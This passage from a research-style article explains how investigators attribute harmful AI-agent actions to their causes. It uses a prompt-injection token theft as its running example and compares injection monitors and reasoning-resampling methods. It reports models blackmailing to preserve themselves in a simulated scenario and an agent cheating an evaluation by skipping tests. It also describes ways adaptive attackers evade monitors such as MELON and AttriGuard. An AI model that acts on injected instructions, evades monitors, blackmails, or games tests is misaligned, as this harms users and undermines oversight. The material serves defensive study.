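She and colleagues compared this with simply asking a language model whether the action was aligned. The figures are averages over ten models on two test suites:

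| Measure | Simple judgement | ProvenanceGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Error on misaligned runs, Agent-SafetyBench | 42.9% | 1.8% |
| Error on misaligned runs, WorkBench | 32.1% | 17.3% |
| Interventions in successful runs, WorkBench | 30.5% | 12.8% |

The improvement is large on Agent-SafetyBench, but on WorkBench the system still misjudged about one misaligned run in six. It also intervened in about one successful run in eight, which could become tiresome if each intervention requires the user's confirmation. On aligned runs, She and colleagues found no statistically significant rise in needless interventions, though that doesn't rule out a small one.

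In the GitLab theft, the tool check should stop the agent at step 5, because creating a token doesn't help to add a thumbs-up. Tracing the arguments wouldn't help on its own, because the token's name does come from an earlier result, the page with the hidden instruction. Tracing shows where a value came from, but not whether its source has authority over the agent.

### Why a refused action needs its own node

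A graph of successful calls leaves out what the agent tried and failed to do. A refused call returns no data, so there is no value to draw an arrow from. But the agent reads the refusal and may base its next action on it. A refusal can also reveal something about the protected material, and the agent can pass that information on in a later, permitted call.

In *Causality Laundering*, Chinaei (2026) adds a node for each refused action and draws an arrow from it to the agent's next tool call. For example, if a guard stops the agent from opening the tokens page and the agent then creates a token with a typed command, the arrow connects the refusal to the command.

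Chinaei calls these arrows counterfactual, but nobody reruns the agent to see whether it would have acted differently. The arrows depend only on the order of events, because the model's internal reasoning isn't visible. They will sometimes link a refusal to an unrelated call, which Chinaei accepts for the sake of caution. They can also miss the right call. For example, if the agent checks the time before it types the command, the arrow leads to the time check.

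### Values and influences

The deploy token is a long random string, so if the same string leaves in step 7, it almost certainly came from step 5. The stranger's address is nearly as easy to follow. Short or common values are less reliable, since "read" could appear on every page the agent opened. Agent-Sentry's text search ignores values shorter than three characters for that reason.

An input can influence an action without supplying any of the data in it. The agent opens the settings and tokens pages because of the hidden instruction in the issue, but the only argument in both calls is the project, which the user named. The graph therefore has an arrow from the user's request to each page and none from the issue. Someone reading it literally would conclude that the user's request caused both visits.

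An injected action doesn't always take an argument from an untrusted source, although Sequeira and colleagues write that it always takes at least one. Their claim holds for the token and the address. But if the issue had told the agent to delete the project, the only argument would have been the project's name, which came from the user. A trace that follows arguments back from the deletion would never reach the issue, though a classifier might still detect an unusual sequence of calls. In the AgentTracer example, the call that cleared the agent's memory had no arguments.

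An investigator could instead draw an arrow from the result of every call to every later call. That would include the missing influence but bring back dependency explosion. If nothing leaves the context window, a run of 100 calls would have 4,950 arrows. To find out which arrows matter, the investigator has to remove a result from the context and see whether the agent still does the same thing.

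## Testing a suspected input by removing it

In a counterfactual test, an investigator reruns the agent without one input and checks whether the harmful action still happens. If the action becomes much rarer, it depended on that input. Every rerun takes time and money, so the investigator usually starts with a few suspected inputs, perhaps ones found using a provenance graph.

For the GitLab theft, the test has four steps:

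1. Restore the agent to a moment before the harmful action, with the same model, settings, notes and context window.
2. Make a second version in which harmless text replaces the suspected input.
3. Run each version several times on a copy of GitLab that creates only fake tokens.
4. Count how often each version sends a token to the stranger's address.

The difference between the two rates is the leave-one-out score:

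score = rate with the input − rate without it

Suppose the investigator suspects the issue text and restores the run to just before step 5, where the agent creates the token. In this hypothetical case, the agent sends the token in 16 of 20 reruns with the issue text and in 4 of 20 without it, so the score is 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60.

Twenty reruns leave a lot of room for chance. The standard error of the difference is

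√(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 20 + 0.2 × 0.8 ÷ 20) ≈ 0.126

A rough 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from 0.35 to 0.85. The issue text clearly contributed, but the size of its effect is uncertain. Halving the interval's width would take 80 reruns of each version.

The agent still committed four thefts without the issue text, even though the stranger's address came from the issue. It may have copied the address and the plan into its notes between steps 2 and 5, and those notes are still in its context window. Restoring the run to just before step 2 would remove them, so the score would then include the text's effect through the notes. But longer reruns use more compute and give the agent more chances to diverge from its original actions.

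Rerunning each version once is not enough, even with the model's random sampling turned off. *AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that some variation remains, mainly because a provider may send the same request to differently configured systems. If the original agent sampled its answers at random, turning sampling off also means testing a different agent.

Testing more inputs produces more false links by chance. If an investigator tests 20 harmless inputs and reports every score whose 95% interval excludes zero, about one will seem to have an effect. Repeating the test on that input with fresh reruns would usually show no effect.

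### Two inputs with the same instruction

Suppose the stranger files two issues with the same hidden instruction, and the agent reads both. The agent sends the token at a rate of 0.8 when either or both issues are present, and 0.2 when neither is. Removing one issue leaves the other in place, so each gets a leave-one-out score of 0.8 − 0.8 = 0, which wrongly suggests that neither issue had an effect.

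Wang, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *TracLLM*, describe this weakness and explain how the Shapley value avoids it. The Shapley value divides a joint effect among its contributors. The investigator adds the inputs one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much each one raises the rate:

| Order of adding | Rise from issue A | Rise from issue B |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 | 0.8 − 0.8 = 0 |
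| B, then A | 0.8 − 0.8 = 0 | 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 |
| Average | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The two values add up to 0.6, the full effect of both issues.

Now suppose the stranger splits the instruction between two issues instead. Issue A tells the agent to create a token, and issue B tells it where to send the token. Neither issue alone raises the rate above 0.2, but together they raise it to 0.8. Leave-one-out gives each issue 0.6, which adds up to twice the real effect. The Shapley value is again 0.3 for each issue, the same as when either issue was sufficient alone. The project's owner therefore can't tell from the Shapley values whether deleting one issue would stop the attack, which it does only if the agent needs both.

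With two suspects, reporting all four rates (neither issue, A alone, B alone and both) is better, which takes 80 reruns at 20 per combination. Each further suspect doubles the number of combinations, so 20 suspects would have more than a million. In practice, people estimate Shapley values from a random sample of the orders in which the suspects could be added.

### Weakening what the tools return

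Running an agent 40 more times takes too long for live monitoring, so AttriGuard makes one comparison for each step. It keeps the user's request and the agent's earlier actions, but uses a second language model to rewrite everything the tools have returned so that the agent gets the information without being given instructions. The second model turns code-like structures into ordinary sentences and instructions into descriptions. For example, an instruction to send a report becomes a statement that the text contains such an instruction.

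The agent then proposes its next step again, using the rewritten history. AttriGuard blocks any original tool call that does not reappear. The two calls need not match exactly, because an agent may word an email differently each time. If they use the same tool with different arguments, another model checks whether the original call fits the user's request.

AttriGuard should stop the agent at step 3 of the GitLab theft, because an agent that has read only that "the text says someone should create a token" has little reason to open the settings page.

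He et al. tested AttriGuard on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, travel and banking tasks with planted attacks. They left out 62 of the 944 attack cases because the attack needed no tool call or because the user had told the agent to do whatever the outside text said. In the remaining cases, four standard attacks succeeded 16.9% of the time on average against an undefended Gemini 2.5 Flash, and never with AttriGuard. With no attack present, adding AttriGuard raised the number of tasks Gemini completed from 53 to 62 out of 92, but lowered the number Llama 3.3 70B completed from 55 to 50. Runs took about three times as long with AttriGuard.

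Long tasks are harder for AttriGuard because every legitimate call has to pass. If each call has a 99% chance of reappearing, an 18-call task has only an 83% chance of finishing without a mistaken block. On AgentDojo's travel tasks, some of which need 18 calls, Llama's success rate fell by about 20% with AttriGuard.

He and colleagues also tested AttriGuard against an attacker who knew the defence and made 200 attempts at each of 61 cases. The attacker succeeded in 4 cases with Gemini and 6 with Llama, each time getting the agent to visit a certain website. The attack text no longer told the agent to go there and only mentioned that the site had more information. Since an agent might reasonably look for more information to help its user, it visited the site again in the rerun. AttriGuard tests whether an action depends on a command in outside text, so it can miss text that influences an agent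 without commanding it.

AttriGuard also doesn't show which text was responsible, because it rewrites all the texts together. An investigator could find out by rewriting one text at a time.

### Hiding the user's request

*MELON* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) removes the user's request and keeps the suspicious texts. At each step, a second copy of the agent receives everything the tools have returned, along with a neutral task, such as summarising the content and carrying out any instructions in it. If both copies propose similar tool calls, the user's request probably didn't cause them, so MELON reports an attack and stops the run.

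The second copy has no user task to finish and often starts on the attacker's task sooner. MELON therefore keeps a list of all the copy's calls and compares each new call in the real run with the whole list.

On AgentDojo, MELON reduced the average success rate of four attacks on GPT-4o from 16.1% to 0.24%. It also roughly doubled the cost of model calls and lowered the share of harmless tasks the agent completed from 80.4% to 68.0%. MELON wrongly reported an attack in 9 of 97 harmless tasks. In all nine, the user had asked the agent to follow instructions from somewhere else, such as a to-do list on a web page. Zhu and colleagues consider these real security risks rather than errors, which is fair, but the users still didn't get their tasks done.

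The GitLab example shows another way MELON could go wrong. The real agent adds a thumbs-up because the user asked, but the second copy might add one because it is told to follow any instructions it finds, including those in the style guide. MELON would then stop a harmless action because the calls match. A match shows that the tool results were enough to produce the action, but it doesn't show that they caused it in the real run.

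Zhu and colleagues examined 66 attacks that MELON missed. Of these, 73% worked through the agent's written answer, for instance by persuading the user to buy something expensive, so there was no harmful tool call to compare. In another 15%, the real agent used information it already had, while the second copy fetched it again.

MELON did much worse against attackers who adapted to it. In a test by He and colleagues with 200 attempts per case, 50 of 61 attacks on Gemini succeeded. An attacker could evade MELON with an instruction that works only alongside the user's actual request, because the second copy never gets that request.

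Zhu and colleagues prove that errors would shrink quickly if a monitor averaged many such comparisons, each with a different neutral task. The proof assumes the comparisons make mistakes independently, but copies of one model reading the same text will probably make many of the same mistakes.

Stopping the run also leaves the user's task unfinished. Under the most successful of the four attacks, GPT-4o completed 32.9% of user tasks with MELON and 54.1% without it. *AgentSentry* (2026) proposes cleaning the agent's context so that the agent can continue safely. Agents using this method completed an average of 74.55% of user tasks on AgentDojo under attack.

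### Removing one text at a time

Kim, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalArmor*, come closest to the leave-one-out test. Their system acts only when the agent proposes a risky action, such as sending a message or changing a file. It calculates how much the user's request and each tool result raise the probability P of that action:

influence of X = [log P(action, given everything) − log P(action, given everything except X)] ÷ length of the action's text

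Suppose the probability of creating the token is 0.80 with all inputs present, 0.20 without the issue page, and 0.76 without the user's request. Before dividing by length, the issue page's influence is log(0.80 ÷ 0.20) ≈ 1.39 and the request's is log(0.80 ÷ 0.76) ≈ 0.05. By default, CausalArmor flags any tool result with more influence than the request, so it flags the issue page. Dividing by length doesn't change which influence is larger, because the action is the same in both calculations. It matters only if the operator adds a safety margin to the comparison.

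CausalArmor then has a language model remove instructions from the flagged text, and the agent chooses its action again. It also hides the reasoning the agent wrote after reading that text, because that reasoning can still lead to the harmful action. In one of Kim and colleagues' examples, a banking agent read a landlord's notice that contained a planted demand for a payment. After the demand was removed, the agent's earlier reasoning still described the payment as necessary, and the agent sent it. When such reasoning was left visible, the average success rate of attacks rose from 0.29% to 1.75%. Similar reasoning could also explain the 4 thefts in 20 reruns without the issue text.

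CausalArmor saves time by measuring influence without rerunning the agent. It uses a smaller model, Gemma 3 12B, to calculate how probable the proposed action is with each text removed, and it can do all of these calculations in one batch. The scores therefore measure each text's influence on Gemma, not on the agent. Kim and colleagues tested whether using Gemma as a substitute helped stop attacks, because commercial models usually don't provide the probabilities needed for a direct comparison. The substitute is good enough for a live monitor, but an investigator should confirm the result by rerunning the actual agent.

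Each tool result gets a single score, so CausalArmor can't distinguish the hidden instruction from the colleague's comment on the same page. If two pages contained the same instruction, removing either one would change little. The user's request also has little influence on the theft, so all three scores could be close to zero, and small differences would decide the outcome.

Kim and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could spread an instruction thinly over several texts, but they doubt this is easy. In the AgentDojo attacks they examined, one text usually contained the decisive order, even when others had prepared for it. But those attackers weren't trying to divide their influence evenly, so the examples don't show how hard that would be.

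The main AgentDojo results for the three systems are:

| | AttriGuard | MELON | CausalArmor |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it changes | Rewrites all tool results | Replaces the user's request | Removes the request and each tool result in turn |
| When it tests | Before every tool call | Before every tool call | Before risky actions only |
| What it compares | Whether the same call reappears | Whether the call appears without the request | How much each removal lowers the action's probability |
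| Model | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o | Gemini 3 Pro |
| Successful attacks, before and after | 16.9% → 0% | 16.1% → 0.24% | 5.1–8.9% → 0–0.11% |
| Harmless tasks completed, before and after | 57.6% → 67.4% | 80.4% → 68.0% | 92.8% → 86.6% |
| Cost | About 2.8 times the running time | About twice the model calls | About 1.2 times the running time |

Readers can't rank the systems from these columns, because the agents and attacks differed. The running times were also measured under different conditions, with AttriGuard's taken from runs under attack and CausalArmor's from harmless runs.

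Kim and colleagues also tried a harder setting, in which an attacking model could read a shopping agent's conversation and rewrite the product catalogue. Attacks on Gemini 3 Pro succeeded 88.9% of the time without a defence and 3.7% with CausalArmor. The share of harmless tasks completed fell only from 73.6% to 71.0%.

### Modelling the removal on a graph

CausalTrace, the detector by Mothukuri and Parizi, uses a calculation instead of a rerun. It turns the log into a structural causal model, a graph with a rule for how each event depends on the events that point to it. Software can then set the hidden instruction to "absent" and calculate how later events would change. The computer scientist Judea Pearl developed the mathematics for this.

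The graph has three types of edge. In the GitLab theft, they might look like this:

- A data dependency connects step 5 to step 6, because the request contains the token.
- A trust transfer connects the hidden instruction to the agent's decision to open the settings, because the agent gives a stranger's text the authority of its user.
- A state enablement connects opening the tokens page to creating the token, because the page makes that action possible.

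A trust transfer could supply the link from the issue to the settings page that was missing from Agent-Sentry's graph.

CausalTrace also searches the graph forwards from the injection and backwards from the harm. Events that both searches reach form the likely chain of attack. This would exclude a page that the agent read because of the injection if no path led from that page to the theft.

Testing whether such a graph is right requires knowing which events caused which. Mothukuri and Parizi built CausalBench, a benchmark of partly realistic runs with labeled causal edges. The runs come from groups of agents that use services such as GitHub, Slack and Gmail, and a program inserts the attacks. The full evaluation also uses crowdsourced runs, existing agent benchmarks and real scenarios.

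The paper's abstract describes CausalTrace's detection as strong, its edge recall as high and its overhead as minimal, but it gives no numbers for these and no false-positive rate. Edge recall is the share of true causal edges that the method finds. It does not count false edges, so a graph that connected every event to every later event would have perfect recall but be useless to an investigator.

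A calculated removal is also only as reliable as the graph. Suppose the software draws a trust transfer from the style guide to the decision to create a token only because the agent read the guide first. Removing the guide may then prevent the theft in the graph, even though removing it from a real run would change nothing. Rerunning the agent without the guide can expose that mistake. In *Causal Agent Replay*, Shah (2026) also represents a run as a structural causal model, but intervenes on steps of the recorded run to find the one that caused the failure. Shah prefers this to asking a language model which step was responsible, noting that the best models identify the right step only about 14% of the time on one benchmark.

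### Finding the influential passages in a long context

A context window can hold hundreds of passages, too many to test with 20 reruns each. TracLLM narrows the list. Like CausalArmor, it keeps the model's output fixed and calculates how probable that output is with different passages present.

To find the five most influential passages out of 200, for example, TracLLM divides them into 10 groups of 20, scores each group, and keeps the five highest-scoring groups. It then halves those groups, scores the 10 new ones, and repeats the process until each remaining group contains one passage. This takes at most six rounds, or about 60 group scores. Scoring a single group can still require many calculations if the score uses the Shapley value.

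Some passages matter only in combination. If the output is "Alice is taller than Charlie", the passage "Alice is taller than Bob" contributes little unless "Bob is taller than Charlie" is also present. An ordinary Shapley average mixes a passage's few large contributions with many small ones, so TracLLM averages only the largest, for example the top 20%. It also scores each passage with several methods and keeps the highest score. These choices make it easier to find a weak cause, but they may also favour a harmless passage that happened to get one high score.

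In one test, an attack called PoisonedRAG planted false passages among the documents a model used to answer questions. TracLLM found 89% of the false passages.

*AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) reduces the computation needed by using attention weights. These are numbers inside a language model that control how much each piece of earlier text affects its processing of a later piece. AttnTrace scores each passage using only its most heavily weighted words, because the rest are mostly noise. When two passages contain the same instruction, the attention weight can be split between them, making both look unimportant. AttnTrace therefore repeats the calculation on random selections of passages, some of which include only one of the two.

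On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several documents to answer, AttnTrace had a precision and recall of 0.95, compared with 0.80 for TracLLM. Precision is the share of reported passages that were responsible, and recall is the share of responsible passages that the method reported. AttnTrace took about 10 seconds per case, while TracLLM took more than 100.

AttnTrace needs access to the model's internal numbers, which users of a commercial model usually don't have. Heavy attention to a passage also doesn't prove that the output depended on it, since a model may attend to an instruction and then refuse it. These tools report as many passages as the investigator requests, so if one hostile passage caused the output and the investigator asks for five, at least four of the results are false links. They are best used to choose which passages to test by rerunning the agent without them.

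Both teams warn against asking a language model to cite the passages it used. This takes less compute, but an attacker can plant an instruction to cite something else.

### Rerunning without repeating the harm

Real reruns of the GitLab theft would be dangerous, because the 40 reruns in the first example would have sent the stranger 20 more working tokens. Other actions, such as payments or deletions, might be impossible to undo.

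The simplest precaution is to record the agent's proposed actions without carrying them out. AttriGuard's second version works this way, which is enough to test one step. To follow the agent from step 5 to step 7, the investigator needs something to answer the agent's tool calls. Software can return the recorded result when the agent repeats an earlier call, but a new call needs a simulated answer. If the simulated GitLab rejects a token name that the real one would have accepted, the agent may give up for a reason unrelated to the issue text.

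### Removing an input without changing the task

Removing too much can also give a misleading result. If the investigator deletes the whole issue, an agent told to react to it may stop or ask the user for help. The agent won't send a token, but it won't have done its task either, so the deletion doesn't show that the hidden instruction mattered. It is better to replace only the instruction with harmless text of a similar length and check that the agent still adds its thumbs-up.

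Replacing the colleague's comment and the style guide separately with harmless text, in the same way, provides a comparison. If the theft rate stays near 0.8 after either replacement, the change in the first test is unlikely to come from the editing itself.

Even careful rewriting can remove facts the agent needs. In tests by He and colleagues, an agent completed 61.8% of harmless tasks when it acted directly on AttriGuard's weakened texts, and 70.6% when it acted on the original texts and AttriGuard used the weakened ones only for checking.

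A harmless input can also get a high score. When the administrator asks the agent to deal with the hosting company's issue about an expired token, removing the issue text would leave the agent with no reason to send a new token, so the leave-one-out score could be as high as in the theft. MELON would probably stop this legitimate task, because its second copy would also follow the company's request. AttriGuard would be more likely to allow it, because the administrator's request would still give the agent a reason to act after the issue's wording was weakened.

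## Finding the reasoning step behind an action

Rerunning the GitLab agent without the hidden instruction can show that the theft depended on the instruction, but not when the agent decided to follow it. Other harmful actions, such as the support agent's change to a whole organisation's password rules, have no hostile input to remove. In both cases, the investigator has to find the step in the agent's own work that turned the run towards harm.

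### The decisive step

The decisive step is the earliest mistake whose correction would have changed the outcome. Because agents behave partly at random, a correction counts as changing the outcome only if it makes the harm much rarer over many reruns.

Suppose four steps in the GitLab log look suspicious. The investigator reruns the agent many times from each one, first keeping what the agent did and then substituting a sensible alternative. With invented rates, the results might be:

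| What the agent did | Thefts if the step stays | Thefts after a correction |
|---|---|---|
| After step 2, noted that the issue mentions a deploy token | 30% | 28% |
| Before step 3, decided that the token was part of the user's request | 80% | 5% |
| At step 5, created the token | 90% | 55% |
| At step 6, built the request | 95% | 60% |

The note is the first suspicious step, but correcting it changes almost nothing. The decisive step is the decision before step 3. Corrections at steps 5 and 6 have less effect because the decision is still in the context window and the agent often tries again. Not opening the issue at step 1 would also have prevented the theft, but opening it wasn't a mistake, since the user had asked the agent to react to it.

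The same pattern appears in ordinary failures. In an example from *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), one agent retrieves a table of films at step 12, another overlooks one of the films at step 16, and step 19 reports five films instead of six. Step 16 is decisive, because the table was correct and step 19 only passed on the error. Shah likewise says that the step that carries out a harmful action is usually not the step where the decision was made.

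### Asking a model to read the log

Most research on decisive steps concerns failed tasks, and much of it uses Who&When, a 2025 benchmark of 184 failed runs by teams of agents. An algorithm assembled the teams for 126 of the runs, and people designed those for the other 58. Several annotators read the logs separately, named the agent and step responsible for each failure, and settled disagreements by discussion.

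The benchmark compares three ways for a language model to find the fault: reading the whole log at once, judging one step at a time until it finds the error, or repeatedly narrowing the log to the half that contains the error. The original step accuracies were 25.5% for teams designed by the algorithm and 8.8% for teams designed by humans. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) reports that always naming the last step would have scored 12% on the human-designed teams.

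Newer models do better. Deng and colleagues repeated the three methods with GLM-5.2 and compared them with DeFA, their own system. They also used 300 text runs from a successor benchmark, Who&When Pro:

| Method | Right agent, Who&When | Right step, Who&When | Within three steps, Who&When | Right step, Who&When Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole log at once | 62.5% | 17.9% | 68.5% | 69.7% |
| One step at a time | 46.7% | 27.2% | 60.9% | 69.0% |
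| Repeated halving | 54.9% | 31.5% | 60.9% | 64.3% |
| DeFA | 72.3% | 52.7% | 71.7% | 80.3% |

DeFA has a model draw a graph of which steps used which earlier results, mark the suspicious steps, and trace where each error came from and where it spread. The model then uses the graph to choose the decisive step. Another method, *ReCast* (2026), reached 45.4% on the algorithm-designed teams and 33.3% on the human-designed ones.

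Accuracy depends more on the benchmark than on the method. With the same model, reading the whole log at once finds the right step in 17.9% of runs on one benchmark and 69.7% on the other. *Who&When Pro* replays the beginning of a successful run exactly and then inserts one error, so the step where each failure began is known. An inserted error may be easier to notice than a natural one. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) leaves out the benchmark's single-agent runs because performance on them is nearly saturated.

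The labels in the older benchmark are also less certain. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DoVer*, reviewed 29 of its runs and found the label doubtful in 14. In nine of those, the agents had made several attempts at the task, each with its own error. In seven, the reviewers found no clear error at the labelled step. GPT-5 agreed with the label in 53% of the clear cases and 7% of the doubtful ones, so some of its apparent mistakes may be reasonable answers.

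### Changing the step and running the agent again

When a model picks a step from a log as the cause of a failure, that choice is only a hypothesis. DoVer tests it by editing the agents' plan or an instruction at that step and rerunning the agents from there. If the task then succeeds, the hypothesis gains support, but another failure counts against it only if the agents carried out the edited instruction. On two sets of assistant tasks, these edits repaired 18% to 28% of failed attempts, and Ma and colleagues could confirm or reject 30% to 60% of their hypotheses.

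An agent may also succeed after an edit by luck. *CausalFlow* (2026) tries several replacements for a step and holds the step responsible if any of them leads to success. But an agent that succeeds on 28% of retries without correction has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in three tries, which could make a harmless step look responsible.

Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, remove this effect with a placebo. They restore the run to the moment before the suspected step, insert the proposed action, and let the agent continue five times. They then do the same with the agent's original action:

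causal repair = success rate with the new action − success rate with the original action

The placebo matters. When Canale and Soulis replayed the agent's own action at a random step, the agent still succeeded 27.7% of the time.

Thirteen models tried to diagnose 62 failures in a simulated online shop's back office. Grok 4.7 had the highest score, with an average repair of 51.3 percentage points, but none of the differences between models was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Five of the failures were not repaired by any model.

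In one of these runs, an agent handling a late-delivery complaint failed because its email to the customer was missing or incomplete. The diagnoses included these:

| Proposed correction | Successes with it | Successes with the original action | Causal repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 43: send a different email | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | +80 points |
| Step 34: look up a certain order | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +60 points |
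| Step 42: refund a different amount | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 | −60 points |

Corrections at two steps helped, so a successful repair doesn't prove that the investigator has found the only cause, or the earliest one. Correcting the refund at step 42 made success less likely, although one of the models had labeled it the decisive mistake.

Explaining a failure is also different from preventing it. Canale and Soulis had some of the models monitor the same failing runs live and replace one action before it took effect, without knowing how the run would end. GPT-6.1 Sol's average repair fell from 45.2 points to 30.6. It often replaced an early action with a read, after which the agent could still make the same mistake. Three other models showed no significant difference.

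All these tests rely on restoring the run correctly. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, saved 24 states of a simulated environment in which tools sometimes fail at random. Copies restored from the same state always behaved like each other, but they differed from the original run in 9 of 24 cases when 5% of tool calls failed, and in 20 when 20% failed. The saved states had left out the position in the random number sequence, and adding it removed every difference.

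The test shows that investigators need to compare an unedited restored copy with the original run, as well as comparing restored copies with each other. It doesn't show how often differences between the copy and the original would mislead them, because the final result was the same in every case and the test used a fixed program instead of a language model.

### From failed tasks to harmful actions

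Someone investigating a harmful action can use the same reruns and placebos. The outcome may be easier to judge, since the stranger either received the token or didn't.

A harmful action also gives a definite point to trace back from, which many failed tasks lack. In Naagarajan and Streif's study of agents in simulated customer service, always picking the last step matched the labeled step 67% to 96% of the time across three sets of runs. Most of these agents had given up without taking any action that made the task impossible, so the labeled step was the one where they stopped. Replay could confirm a decisive step in only 66 of one model's 596 failures. For failures with a confirmed step, always picking the last step did little better than chance.

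But their replay looks for the first action after which the task can no longer succeed. The closest equivalent in the GitLab theft is step 7, because the owner could still have revoked the token before it left. Step 7 is when the harm became hard to undo, but the agent had decided on it before step 3.

"Correction" is also harder to define, because stopping the agent at any point would prevent the theft. As in tests that remove an input, a correction should count only if the agent still adds its thumbs-up.

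The greatest uncertainty is about deception. The failures in *ReplayRCA* are honest mistakes, which an agent has no reason to disguise, but an agent pursuing a harmful goal might write reasoning intended to mislead its monitor. High scores on honest failures don't show that a log reader would find the decisive step in such a run.

### Replacing one sentence of reasoning

The agent's decision before step 3 was a sentence in its written reasoning, also called its chain of thought. Resampling tests whether a sentence like this affects what the model does. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, use this procedure:

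1. Delete the sentence and everything after it.
2. Let the model continue 100 times, writing a new sentence at that point each time.
3. Ignore continuations whose new sentence means nearly the same as the old one.
4. Let the model continue another 100 times with the original sentence in place.
5. Compare the final answers from the two groups.

Let p(a) be the share of continuations that reach answer a without the sentence, and q(a) the share that reach it with the sentence. The sentence's importance is the sum of this term over all answers:

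p(a) × log(p(a) ÷ q(a))

This sum, called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero if the sentence makes no difference. In the GitLab example, replacing the decision lowers the theft rate from 80% to 5%, so the divergence is 0.05 × log(0.05 ÷ 0.80) + 0.95 × log(0.95 ÷ 0.20) ≈ 1.34. Replacing the earlier note lowers the rate from 30% to 28%, so the divergence is about 0.001. When there are only two outcomes, the difference in rates is easier to understand and shows whether the sentence made the theft more or less likely.

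Bogdan and colleagues tried this on 20 solutions to ten hard maths problems. Sentences that set out a plan, expressed doubt or returned to an earlier point had the most influence. Calculations had less influence, even though they seemed most important when the researchers interrupted the model and made it answer immediately. A calculation often follows automatically from a plan, so replacing the plan changes more. In the theft, the agent's decision to create a token would probably matter more than its reasoning about how to fill in the form.

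The solutions averaged 144 sentences, so testing every sentence in one solution would take about 14,400 continuations. An investigator would have to choose a few sentences to test. The method also requires the full reasoning and the ability to restart the model partway through it, which an outside investigator may not have.

### Stated motives in simulated blackmail

Deleting an idea once may not remove it, because the model can generate it again a few sentences later. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) therefore keep resampling until the idea stays out of the rest of the reasoning. They count how many rounds this takes and measure the effect only in continuations where the idea never returns.

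They applied this to four models in a simulated blackmail scenario, where a model can threaten to expose a man's affair, apparently to protect itself. For each model, they collected 20 chains of reasoning that ended in blackmail and ran 100 continuations per sentence.

Statements in the reasoning such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations" were the easiest ideas to remove. They disappeared after about one to four rounds, and their importance was only about 0.001 to 0.003. If the only outcomes were blackmail and no blackmail, those values would correspond to a change of roughly two to four percentage points from a rate of 30%. Sentences that planned the blackmail had more influence.

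Macar and colleagues conclude that self-preservation doesn't seem to meaningfully drive the blackmail, but their evidence supports only the claim that writing down this motive has little effect. The threat to the model was still in the prompt and could have influenced the plan without the model mentioning it. Testing the motive itself would require removing the threat.

It also matters who writes the replacement sentence. Handwritten sentences expressing doubt or ethical concern had little effect on how often the models chose blackmail, but sentences with similar meanings that the model itself had produced at that point had much larger effects, in some cases preventing blackmail entirely. So if an investigator writes "the token isn't part of this task" into the GitLab agent's reasoning and the theft still happens, that doesn't show the original decision was unimportant. A better test is to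 let the agent write many alternatives and select those with that meaning.

### Does the written reasoning show the cause?

Written reasoning can affect an action without giving the true reason for it. The model's earlier sentences are part of its input as it continues, so a written plan can influence what it does next even if the reasoning omits some of what led to the plan.

Researchers often test whether a model's reasoning reports what influenced its answer by adding a hint to the question. If the hint changes the answer and the reasoning doesn't mention it, the reasoning has left out a cause. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes an experiment by Cornish and Rogers on 445 logic puzzles, in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A planted instruction that looks like useful advice might therefore go unmentioned more often than one that looks hostile.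 *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) suggests that whether the reasoning mentions a cue also depends on how the cue reaches the model, so results from quiz questions may not apply to text that arrives through a tool.

A hint can influence a model's reasoning even when the reasoning doesn't mention it. Macar and colleagues chose 40 questions on which a professor's supposed opinion made a model more likely to give a certain wrong answer. For each question, they took reasoning that led to that answer without mentioning the professor, and gave the model the first part of it along with the question, but without the hint. The more of the reasoning they included, the more often the model gave the wrong answer, usually with no sudden jump at any sentence. When the effect builds gradually like this, there may be no single decisive sentence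 to find.

Agents may also present outside ideas as their own. *XYEval* (2026) gave agents misleading advice from a user and found that they sometimes described it in their reasoning as their own idea or intuition. This could make a bad idea harder to correct. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite an experiment in which models corrected a wrong claim 23 to 93 percentage points more often when it appeared to come from a user, tool or memory than when it appeared in their own reasoning. If the GitLab agent writes "I should create a token", the investigator can't assume that the idea began with the agent.

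There is also evidence that written reasoning is informative when a task needs many steps of thought. In an agent task in *Computation, Not Memory* (2026), writing new reasoning at every step reduced violations of the task's lock rules far more than keeping old reasoning did, and the agent's actions followed its written reasoning. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) describes research in which answers depended more on the written reasoning when problems needed more computation. Many other answers did not depend on the reasoning at all, even when it looked plausible.

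Ezell and colleagues mention an OpenAI agent whose chain of thought revealed its plan to cheat on an evaluation by skipping tests. They also cite a finding that strongly penalising such thoughts during training can teach a model to hide its misconduct. Monitoring can fail even when a task requires written reasoning, as the title of *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) states.

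To carry out the GitLab theft, the agent has to find the right page, fill in a form and build a request, so its plan will probably appear somewhere in its reasoning. The agent's explanation of why it adopted that plan is less reliable than its description of the plan itself.

### Combining the evidence

An investigator of the theft could work in this order:

1. Read backwards from step 7 and mark the places where the agent made or changed a plan. List its stated reasons separately. A model can suggest further candidates, but the investigator should also check the neighbouring steps.
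2. Restore the run before the earliest candidate and continue it without edits. Check that the tools return the same results as in the original run when they receive the same calls.
3. Resample each candidate. Keep the original sentence in one group and use the agent's own alternatives in the other, then count the thefts and the completed thumbs-up reactions. Exclude continuations in which the same plan returns in different words when measuring the effect of removing it entirely.
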